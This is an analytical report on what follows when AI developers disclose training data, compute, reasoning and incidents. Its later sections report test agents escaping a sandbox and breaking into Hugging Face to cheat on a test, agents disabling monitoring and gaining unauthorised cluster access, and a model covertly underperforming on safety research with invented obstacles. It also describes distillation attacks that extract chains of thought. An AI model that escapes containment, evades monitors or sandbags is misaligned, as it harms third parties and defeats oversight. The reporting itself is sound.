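The index's first edition, Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), scored ten companies on 100 indicators. They averaged 37, with Amazon last on 12. About six months later, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored 14 developers on the same indicators, and the average rose to 58. In 2025 it dropped to 41.

Neither change is a like-for-like comparison, because the method differed each year. In 2023 the researchers used whatever information they could find. In 2024 companies sent in reports, and each added facts it had never published for about 17 indicators. In 2025 Wan and colleagues rewrote the test. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and several of the others became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for saying that its model could generate text, but now it has to list the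 abilities it specifically trained for. Fewer companies also took part. The share of contacted companies that agreed to send a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM.

Companies still answer some questionnaires. Cumming (2025) reports in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading companies took part in the Future of Life Institute's safety survey for the first time that winter. Anthropic took part, though it had not written its own report for the transparency index.

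Some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously published. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data, the compute it used, and the resulting energy use and emissions, but it gave none of these for its newer model. Meta had once said it trained on 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips, but for Llama 4 it gave the type of chip and the total hours but not the number of chips. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as its compute provider.

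The effort of preparing such figures is an unlikely reason for AI21 Labs to withdraw them, because it had already worked out how to produce them. Competition is more plausible, and Wan and colleagues link the withdrawals to AI's shift from a research field to a commercial market. Competition explains the OpenAI case less well, because a rival would gain almost nothing from the name of a cloud company. These examples are too few to show whether companies publish more of the easy material as they withdraw the rest.

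### Promises to publish

Governments have also asked for disclosure without requiring it. Sixteen companies signed voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and Jennifer Wang and co-authors (2025) audited what those companies had published about keeping them. According to Wan and colleagues' summary of the audit, the companies gave the least evidence for their commitment to protect model weights, with 11 of the 16 having published nothing on it by the end of 2024. The audit counted only public evidence, so a company that protected its weights well but said nothing would look the same as one that ignored the commitment.

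A year later, eight of the 13 companies in the index described such protections. The two groups of companies differ, but Wan and colleagues say that the index prompted some of the new disclosures. If so, companies didn't disclose more earlier partly because nobody had asked a precise enough question. Anthropic and Google both answered this question, although they cite security when they withhold other information. The index requires only modest detail, and the researchers believe that disclosing it gives attackers little or no help.

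Compliance with the Seoul commitments of May 2024 is easier to check. Sixteen companies agreed to publish a safety framework, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies with a published framework as of December 2025, so at least eight of the 20 had not published one. The list includes xAI, which tied for last in the transparency index, but not IBM, which ranked first.

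A framework is fairly easy to publish because it describes plans. Most of the burden comes later, if the company reaches one of its own thresholds and has to delay a model or explain why it did not. Vague wording reduces that burden.

### Late and missing documents

A developer can also meet an expectation late, or only in part. Google's delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro matters for the index because the indicator on risk evaluations requires results at release, and Google is not among the four companies that earned credit for it. Google says it may release a model in stages, first to its own staff, then to trusted outside testers, then to a small share of users. Releasing in stages is sensible for safety, but it makes it easier to dispute when a model card is due.

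Meta published a model card for Llama 4 but no technical report. Its Llama 2 report listed the kinds of content the model should avoid, such as help with crime and unqualified medical advice, but Wan and colleagues found no equivalent for Llama 4. OpenAI released a system card for o3, but it contains much less information than GPT-4's did about how the company enforces its usage rules. Neither omission protects an obvious trade secret. A list of forbidden topics helps rivals very little, and Meta had published one before.

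Keeping documents current doesn't seem to take enough work to explain such gaps. Every company in the index maintains a change log, and OpenAI updates its own whenever it ships a new version of a model. Companies also gained almost 10 points on average by replying to their draft scores, in a round that initially had a one-week deadline. Some of those points came from correcting the researchers' mistakes, but others came from clearer or fuller answers, which suggests that the companies could supply this information at short notice.

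Standard forms reduce the work further. In 2025 Wan and colleagues gave companies a sample answer for each indicator, and IBM followed the samples' format almost throughout. The researchers' AI agent, built on Claude 4, found relevant information that the human team had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and missed information the humans had found on eight. The human search had taken weeks. An agent can collect what a company has already published in scattered places, but the researchers still had to check its findings, and it can't decide what a company is willing to reveal.

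Timing is probably the more expensive part. A change log can go up after the launch, but a system card that must appear with the model can delay the launch if testing or legal review runs late. For a developer in a close race, delaying its main model by a week may well cost more than the salaries of everyone who worked on the card.

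## What followed when training data, compute and model reasoning were made public

Some developers have published details that most of the industry withholds. The consequences are fairly easy to trace for training data, because anyone who sues over it has to tell a court how they know what the developer used.

### From a research paper to a lawsuit

Meta released its LLaMA language models in February 2023, with a paper that included a table of the training data. The table listed 85 gigabytes of books, which Meta said came from Project Gutenberg, an archive of out-of-copyright works, and Books3, part of a public dataset called The Pile. Three authors sued Meta less than five months after the release.

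Kadrey, Silverman and Golden's *Complaint* (2023) starts its account of the copying from that table. Meta's paper didn't describe what was in Books3, but EleutherAI, the research group that assembled The Pile, had explained in 2020 that Books3 derived from a copy of Bibliotik, a pirate library. The person who compiled Books3 had said publicly that it held all of Bibliotik, or 196,640 books. Anyone could download the dataset, so the plaintiffs could check it for their own titles, and they attached a list of those they found. This information about Books3 was already public when Meta connected the dataset to its own models by naming it.

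Meta disclosed less about its training data in later papers. Its Llama 2 paper, published 11 days after the complaint, described the data as a new mix of publicly available sources and named no book collection. Meta probably chose that wording before the authors sued, though it may have expected such suits. For Llama 3, in 2024, it gave only the rough shares of the data that covered general knowledge, mathematics, code and other languages.

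The authors suing Meta used even these papers to seek data through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant documents. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Public Version of Discovery Order at ECF No. 374*, they asked the court to make Meta hand over data mentioned in particular sections of the Llama 2 and Llama 3 papers.

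Meta has mostly won so far. A judge dismissed some of the authors' claims in 2023, and *Court Grants Motion To Dismiss in Kadrey AI Training Data Case* (2023), a summary by the law firm Skadden, says the ruling nearly ended some of their legal theories. In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria accepted Meta's defence of fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, he reasoned that training a language model to learn statistical patterns from books has a very different purpose from reading them, and that the authors had not presented adequate evidence of harm. Publishers Weekly reports that Chhabria repeatedly warned that the ruling did not make Meta's use of the books lawful.

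The case continues on another legal theory. In March 2026 the court let the authors add a claim that Meta uploaded parts of pirated books to other people while downloading them through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system. The two sides were still fighting over documents about this in July, according to National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026). Naming Books3 has therefore led to three years of litigation for Meta, but no damages for training on the books. The remaining claim is about how Meta obtained and shared books, which the LLaMA paper didn't discuss.

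### The suits against Apple and Salesforce

In April 2024 Apple released OpenELM, a free set of small research models, and documented the datasets it had used, including RedPajama. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Hit With Copyright Class Action Over Pirated Books Dataset* (2025) reports that two authors sued Apple in September 2025, citing this disclosure and a note from RedPajama's host, Hugging Face, that the dataset included Books3. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Hit With AI Copyright Lawsuit Filed by 'Lady Emily' Author* describes a third suit, in which a novelist also cited datasets that she said Apple had acknowledged using.

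In its answer to the authors' consolidated complaint, Apple (2026) admits training OpenELM on RedPajama's "Books" subset. It says OpenELM is non-commercial and plays no part in Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on its devices. But the authors are also suing over Apple Intelligence, and Apple admits that the datasets for some of its own foundation models contained books or parts of books. It pleads fair use. Keller Rohrback, a law firm for the authors, lists no trial date. A few lines of documentation for a free research model thus helped the authors sue over one of Apple's main products.

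Salesforce, which sells business software, disclosed some of its training data sources and later withdrew the information, according to Tanzer and Gilmore's *Class Action Complaint* (2025). Its June 2023 announcement of the XGen models included a chart that listed "RedPajama-Books" among the training data. When a user asked on the code-sharing site GitHub whether Salesforce could release the data for research, an employee replied the next day with links to RedPajama and The Pile. Tanzer and Gilmore allege that Salesforce replaced the chart in about September 2023 with one that mentioned only "natural language data". By December it was calling the dataset "legally compliant".

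The deletion came about two months after authors sued Meta over the same books, which suggests Salesforce had noticed the legal risk, though the complaint is only the plaintiffs' account. The deletion did not protect the company, since the plaintiffs cite an archived copy of the original announcement and present the deletion itself as part of their case.

Salesforce denies infringing the copyrights of the authors suing it and relies partly on fair use. In their *Joint Case Management Statement and Rule 26(f) Report* (2026), the two sides propose to finish gathering evidence in March or July 2027, and the authors would be ready for trial in June 2028. By mid-March 2026 the lawyers had met seven times about how to search for and exchange electronic documents and still disagreed. The authors want details of every dataset of copyrighted works that Salesforce acquired for AI, as well as the two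 it had named. A developer that discloses one doubtful source may therefore have to hand over its records on all its other sources.

Each suit also makes the next one cheaper to bring. Joseph Saveri's law firm filed the first complaints against both Meta and Salesforce, and the two complaints describe Books3 in almost the same words. Once lawyers have traced a dataset to a pirate library, they can reuse that work against any other developer that names the dataset.

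### Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement

The largest payment resulted from facts in a company's internal records. Three writers sued Anthropic in the summer of 2024, in Bartz v. Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reports that documents disclosed in court showed that people at the company had worried about whether it was legal to use online collections of pirated books, and that Anthropic later switched to buying books.

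The court ruled that Anthropic's training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, and so was its scanning of printed books it had bought. Downloading millions of books from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi, and keeping them in a permanent central library was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026. The settlement covers about 482,000 works at roughly $3,000 each before fees, according to National Law Review. Authors can still sue over works it doesn't cover, what Claude writes and anything Anthropic does later.

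Anthropic told the court that it had not used the two pirate datasets to train any language model it released commercially. If so, a complete and accurate list of the training data for every Claude model on sale would have omitted the files that cost the company $1.5 billion. The liability came from downloading and keeping those files.

### Did disclosure create the liability?

In law, a developer becomes liable by copying books without permission, whether or not it tells anyone. Disclosure changes the chance that someone finds out, and how soon. The extra legal cost is roughly:

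extra legal cost = (chance of paying after disclosure − chance of paying if silent) × amount paid

Bartz gives some idea of the last term. At $3,000 a book, the 196,640 titles in Books3 would cost about $590 million. The real figure would be lower, because the Bartz settlement had conditions, such as when the owner had registered the copyright, that excluded most of the millions of files Anthropic had downloaded. Suppose eligible books would cost a developer $200 million and naming the dataset raises its chance of paying from 10% to 30%. The disclosure then has an expected cost of $40 million, before lawyers' fees. Those chances are invented, but the gain from documenting a free research model more fully is unlikely to come close to that sum.

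A developer that doesn't disclose its training data may still have to pay. Authors also sued the software company Databricks, and the judge dismissed the suit. They came back with evidence they had obtained in discovery, and Bloomberg Law's *Databricks Fails to Shake Authors' AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the judge then let the case go ahead. Silence protects a developer mainly while nobody has enough evidence to get that far, and that evidence could come from former employees, leaked files or a model that recites a novel.

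For Meta, Apple and Salesforce, disclosure seems mostly to have made existing liability easier to find, if a court decides there was any. It also created some new costs, as Meta has had to defend its use of Books3 for years despite winning on that point. The legal cost of disclosure would fall for everyone if higher courts ruled that training on such books is fair use, and rise if they ruled that it isn't.

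### Why developers hide model reasoning

Competitive harm leaves fewer records than a lawsuit because a company that learns from a rival's publication has no reason to announce it. The best evidence concerns distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but competitors can also distill those models without permission.

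A model's chain of thought shows the intermediate steps behind its final answer, so a competitor's student model can learn the method as well as the result. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* gives this as a reason for protecting raw reasoning, since anyone who extracts it may learn things the model left out of its answer and may be able to reproduce the model's abilities.

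Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of trying to copy Claude by generating more than 16 million exchanges with it through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, few enough for many of the accounts to look like ordinary heavy users. A joint advisory on distillation, published in September by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), names six Chinese companies and lists the extraction of chains of thought among their methods. The agencies conclude that copying has significantly shortened these companies' development time and reduced their training costs.

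The same month, OpenAI described a campaign, first seen in July, to make its models reproduce their protected reasoning. The company linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence for the connection, as Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

These counts measure how hard the copiers tried, and the companies reporting them have an interest in governments acting against foreign rivals. A comparison in OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* is a better measure of what raw reasoning is worth. OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, giving some exact reasoning traces and others high-level summaries. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the students with exact traces did better, even after a light round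 of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, reached a result less favourable to developers. They argue that tests of defences usually stop too early, because a real copier would keep training its model after distillation. With further reinforcement learning, models trained on information that customers can already obtain improved as much as models trained on the full hidden traces. The two results may differ because OpenAI used only light reinforcement learning, or because the tasks were different. If Javaheri and colleagues are right about determined copiers, showing raw reasoning would harm developers less than they fear, because paying customers can already obtain much of what developers want to protect.

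Developers still think the protection is worthwhile. OpenAI reports that in its internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that new methods have cut the data copiers harvest by around 90% to 99%. Neither result measures how much worse the copiers' models have become.

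Both companies also present these measures as safety measures. Anthropic warns that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's protections against misuse, and OpenAI is also concerned about skills such as offensive hacking. These worries are reasonable, but hiding the reasoning serves the companies' commercial interests equally well, so the policy alone can't show which motive matters more to them.

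Hiding a model's reasoning hurts customers. O'Shei, a software blogger, objects that users pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an automated agent is going wrong. Developers can meet part of this need without publishing anything, as four did when they let METR read raw chains of thought. But METR was assessing the companies' risks, and a customer trying to stop a faulty agent from deleting files needs to see that agent's reasoning while it is running.

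### What compute figures reveal

OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute or data, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. OpenAI gave these two reasons for the whole list, so readers could not tell which reason applied to compute.

Late in 2026 two leading developers also released data on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the trend in the company's pretraining loss since GPT-3.5. He wanted developers to adopt common limits based partly on this number and to stop at each one until they could monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December with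 the company's own curve. Both curves include unreleased models, although a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), describes such data as among the most sensitive that a leading developer holds.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also revealed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, and many considerably fewer, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A year earlier, Anthropic had scored zero on compute in the transparency index.

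A ceiling like this gives a rival little to copy. By a common rule of thumb, the compute for pretraining is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, the word fragments that the model reads:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A budget of 10^26 operations could train a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens, or one with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion. Readers could not work out either number from an exact total unless the developer also published the model's size. Anthropic's figure is even harder to interpret because it includes later stages of training. An exact compute figure is therefore more sensitive for a company that has already disclosed its architecture.

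Rivals did learn from the ceiling that better methods can replace more compute than many people assumed, since outsiders had often overestimated the compute behind Claude. A competitor might respond by moving staff from building data centres to improving algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, calls the statement bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, because dangerous models may soon need less compute than the monitors are looking for. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more than 10^26 operations.

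In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also volunteered figures on how it allocates compute. Charnock and colleagues had warned that the share of compute spent on internal research could reveal a company's priorities. Anthropic evidently judged that these figures would do little damage, or that the damage was worth accepting.

Anthropic has been far stricter about releasing detailed evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. A month later, Anthropic was willing to release a ceiling on compute,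 which suggests it thinks releasing a coarse figure does it much less harm than releasing the details behind it.

Publishing the coarse figures probably did Anthropic little net harm, partly because it expected to gain from them. It wants developers to agree on limits, and Kaplan describes its loss curve as a response to the one OpenAI published. When two rivals publish the same measure, each learns from the other and neither falls far behind. A company acting alone in 2023 could not have counted on such an exchange. Nobody can yet tell whether the December release harmed Anthropic.

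### Disclosures followed by nothing

Court cases and reports of copying are a biased sample of what follows disclosure, because people rarely record that a company published something and nothing happened. Meta's paper on LLaMA is a small example. It named both Books3 and Project Gutenberg as sources of books, but the authors who sued Meta based their case on Books3 and made no claim about Project Gutenberg. A list of notable lawsuits therefore includes only the Books3 disclosure.

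To estimate the chance of a suit, someone would have to find every developer that had documented using The Pile or RedPajama and count how many were sued by authors. Both datasets were free to download, so many small companies and university groups may have named them without being sued. Meta, Apple and Salesforce can afford large damages, which makes them more attractive to sue.

The records also omit some of the harm, because a rival may quietly adopt a method from a published paper, and a developer may pay a rights holder privately before any case reaches court. The benefits are just as hard to see. The GitHub user who asked Salesforce for its training data wanted to study how the models behaved, and anything anyone learned from the employee's reply would not appear in a copyright complaint.

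## What followed when developers reported incidents and dangerous test results

A developer that says nothing about its training data may never be held accountable for it. An incident that harms another company is harder to conceal, because the affected company has its own records and may publish first.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It used fewer safeguards than its public products have, to measure the most the models could do, and ran the tests in an environment it believed had no open route to the internet. AI agents running on two of the models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on the test, as Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release was responsible for most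 of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets but did not affect its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. It knew that an autonomous AI agent was responsible but not which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity, and the next day its staff connected this to Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) went public on 21 July in a post that called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident" and explained that it had run the test without the classifiers that normally stop its models from attempting high-risk hacking. A week later it added that the agents had also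 got into four accounts on other services, and that agents in other tests had accessed a few more.

OpenAI published the fullest account on 26 August, in a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It disclosed that one of its teams had noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related outage in early July didn't grasp what this meant, and testing resumed after they had fixed the immediate faults. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, published their own investigation, also on 26 August.

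By 21 July, silence was a poor option for OpenAI because Hugging Face was already reconstructing what the agents had done and might have traced them to the company. OpenAI's first post therefore probably added little to its legal risk, and it earned some goodwill. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI in a statement included in the post.

The August report was more voluntary, because outsiders had no obvious way to learn what an OpenAI team had noticed in May. Axios put that detail in its headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

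### Anthropic, Meta and California's law

According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days after OpenAI did. Going second probably harmed them less, because OpenAI had already drawn most of the attention and a problem that several companies share reflects less badly on each of them. Silence had also become riskier, since anyone who read OpenAI's post would wonder whether the same thing had happened elsewhere. The later disclosures helped OpenAI too. When California sued OpenAI in November, the company's spokesman objected that the state was singling out one company over a challenge that every major lab had identified.

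Constantin, citing Politico, writes that the attack fell outside the disclosure and enforcement rules of California's SB 53, so OpenAI did not have to report it. On 21 August OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked the state to extend the law to frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor those models for serious incidents. It was the first major developer to ask for changes to the law.

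OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past an outside party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face attack fits this definition. In the same month, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, which probably wouldn't count unless the cluster held another party's confidential information. OpenAI separately asked for stronger rules to stop models from circumventing a developer's internal security, but those rules would require developers to protect their systems better, not to report failures.

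OpenAI had little to lose from the request, since it had already disclosed the incident that the new rule would cover, while its rivals would have to disclose theirs. OpenAI may also think the rule is good policy, and a company with either motive would have made the same request.

### The consequences for OpenAI

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
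| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible |
| 3 August | News breaks that 15 state attorneys general have told OpenAI to preserve its records |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |
| September | California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announces a formal investigation |
| 29 September | A non-profit law group, LASST, sues OpenAI |
| 30 September | Bonta serves a subpoena |
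| 16 November | Bonta sues OpenAI |

Republican attorneys general were the first officials to react, as Mack (2026) reported in *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. They asked for everything relating to the intrusion, including the agents' use of "any other accounts or services", according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). OpenAI had disclosed those other accounts less than a week earlier. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, Pennsylvania's attorney general inaccurately described the model as one that OpenAI had "released", although OpenAI had said it was an internal prototype.

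Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) is suing OpenAI, accusing it of breaking California's anti-hacking law. The group is asking for a court order against further intrusions, but not for damages, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. A recent state law, AB 316, prevents OpenAI from arguing that the AI acted on its own. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

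Bonta's suit is the more serious one. He alleges that OpenAI endangered the public and misled it about safety, and he is seeking court orders, restitution, civil penalties and the profits from the alleged violations. Xinhua reports a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. The total would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, but $5 billion if it counted one misleading statement to each of a million customers. A court order restricting how OpenAI trains and tests its models could matter more than either sum.

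The incident has also weakened OpenAI's position in other cases. At least eight states were already suing it over harm to children and deceptive medical advice from ChatGPT. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) shows that hacking had become part of those disputes by October. In late September, Florida asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further, as Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*.

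OpenAI's sales show less sign of harm. The company says the incident did not affect its customers' data or the availability of its products, so customers had little direct reason to leave. A cautious business might still hesitate to give OpenAI's agents access to its own systems, but no published data isolate that effect.

Most of these losses come from both the attack and the disclosure, whose effects are hard to separate. OpenAI also locked away the research model and delayed some of its most advanced training. It would have had to do much of that even if it had fixed the problem in secret, so those losses don't count as a result of disclosing.

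### Published findings as evidence of knowledge

Plaintiffs in several of these suits want to show that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous. OpenAI's own publications help them do it.

LASST's lawyers quote OpenAI's account of the test, including its admission that the classifiers were off. They argue that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta similarly calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He also says that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped in the preceding weeks, which is close to what OpenAI had admitted in August.

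Bonta also uses findings unrelated to the Hugging Face hack. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that he cites two of OpenAI's autumn publications. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. In November, it published research that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Safety researchers want developers to share results like these, and California's lawyers were using them against OpenAI within weeks.

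Similar evidence appears in chatbot cases. OpenAI acknowledged that its GPT-4o model had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a private plaintiff quotes this as an admission, just before alleging that OpenAI knew the product was dangerous.

General warnings can be used in the same way, even when they reveal nothing about a particular model. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026).

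An admission does the most damage when it contradicts something the company said earlier, so an honest incident report is less risky for a developer that has promised less. Part of Bonta's case is that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight. Those assurances did OpenAI almost no harm when it made them. After OpenAI described the failure in detail, Bonta could compare the two accounts and allege deception. Florida's June *Complaint* similarly opens by citing ChatGPT's page on parental controls, followed by the words "Not so."

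As with training data, OpenAI would have been protected by staying silent mainly until a case survived a motion to dismiss. Disclosure can also help a defendant. OpenAI has answered Bonta partly by citing the technical and independent reports published since July as proof that it takes the problem seriously.

### Reports about misuse by outsiders

Developers also report incidents in which somebody else is to blame. In a threat-intelligence report, a company describes how criminals or foreign governments tried to misuse its model and what it did to stop them. Anthropic published two such reports in 2025 and another in September 2026.

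These reports make the company that writes them look good, because they include only the cases it caught, and readers can't count the ones it missed. They also imply that the model is capable enough for a spy agency to want. Preparing them takes fairly little extra work, because staff have to investigate suspicious accounts before banning them anyway. The main risk is that a detailed account might help criminals avoid detection next time, but the company can leave those details out.

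By contrast, OpenAI had no outsider to blame when it wrote about the Hugging Face incident. It had to report that it had chosen to run the test with reduced safeguards, that it had designed the environment that failed, and that its staff had missed the warnings.

Misuse reports still put some legal pressure on developers. A week after Anthropic's September report, 25 attorneys general urged Congress to regulate advanced AI. In a release announcing their letter, the California Attorney General (2026) cited the OpenAI breakouts and Anthropic's report of attempts to use its models to develop biological weapons, spy on governments and commit cybercrime. He treated both as evidence that unchecked AI development endangers Americans.

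But a federal law would bind every developer, including those that had published nothing, while a lawsuit over Hugging Face affects only OpenAI. Anthropic therefore bears only part of any regulatory burden its report creates, and gets all the credit for vigilance. If Anthropic wants stricter regulation, as some leaders of AI companies say they do, the letter may benefit it.

### Unfavourable test results

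Developers can avoid bad test results, unlike incidents, by not testing. OpenAI published a bad result in November 2026, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Its staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles when they asked it to help with some safety research. To measure this, they gave the model matched coding tasks and described the work either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. It completed about 10% of the graded items when they called the work safety research and about 16% when they called it capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the company could not find its exact cause.

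A finding that a model secretly does poor work makes the product look bad, since anyone who pays for a coding agent will wonder whether it does the same to them. Anthropic's result on Mythos's hacking ability at least advertised the model. Publishing tests of what a model can do therefore probably hurts a developer less than publishing tests of how it behaves when it disagrees with its instructions.

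OpenAI did offer a sympathetic interpretation. The drop in performance was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and OpenAI said that openly refusing many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, would arguably have been right. OpenAI may also have expected the problem to become public anyway, since customers can use GPT-6 Astra and an outside researcher could have run much the same comparison. Other developers can now look for the behaviour in their own models, which benefits the public more than it benefits OpenAI.

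OpenAI published at a bad time legally, less than two weeks before Bonta sued and when it already knew he was investigating. It may have gone ahead because it expected little harm, or because the people who decide on research publications gave the legal risk less weight than its lawyers would have, but one report isn't enough to tell which.

Most risk results in system cards are more comfortable for the developer, partly because the developer also interprets them. In a 2025 post, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman examined how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic interpreted theirs. He found that the companies usually didn't explain why their results, which often looked strong, meant a model was safe, especially for biological weapons and hacking. He also thought they were underestimating what their models could do and sharing too little for outsiders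 to tell by how much.

Those system cards are now old, but the incentive he describes hasn't changed. A developer that says in advance what score it would consider dangerous gives critics, and possibly courts, a standard to hold it to. If it publishes only the score and concludes that the risk is acceptable, it gets credit for testing and is much harder to prove wrong. Publishing a result can therefore carry little risk for the developer, even on an alarming subject, as long as it never says what a bad result would have been.

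### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Information also reaches outsiders through individual employees, who can face personal consequences for sharing it. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

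The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

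Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. OpenAI had given METR a lot of non-public information that year, so it evidently didn't object to all contact. A company can want an outside assessment and also want to control what the assessor hears, for reasons such as trade secrets and pending lawsuits.

Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, though, the dismissals probably made disclosure riskier for the remaining staff. An employee who is unsure whether a detail is too sensitive to share with METR now has a strong reason to leave it out. An assessor depends on many such small judgements, and no published policy or model card would show that employees were making them differently.

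### The incidents OpenAI did not publish

Xinhua reports that Bonta alleged OpenAI had acknowledged to his investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, OpenAI had disclosed at most about a third of them, a figure that is usually missing from discussions of disclosure.

The incidents that OpenAI did not publish may have been too minor for a blog post, or more embarrassing than those it published. Bonta says OpenAI has not answered his detailed questions about them. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports Bonta's complaint that the company answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted descriptions of selected incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

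An incident that stays inside a company's own systems is the easiest to withhold, because outsiders are unlikely to discover it. Nobody outside has been hurt, so there may be little to sue over, and nearly all of any legal risk comes from disclosure. In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, much of the legal risk already existed when OpenAI published. One would therefore expect developers to report the incidents that outsiders already know about and withhold the others. The count of 27 out of 80 is consistent with that, but it doesn't show which incidents fell into which group.

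Bonta also made the figure of 80 public quickly, in a complaint 47 days after he served his subpoena on 30 September. A company's answer to an attorney general's subpoena is therefore much less protected than an ordinary confidential filing.

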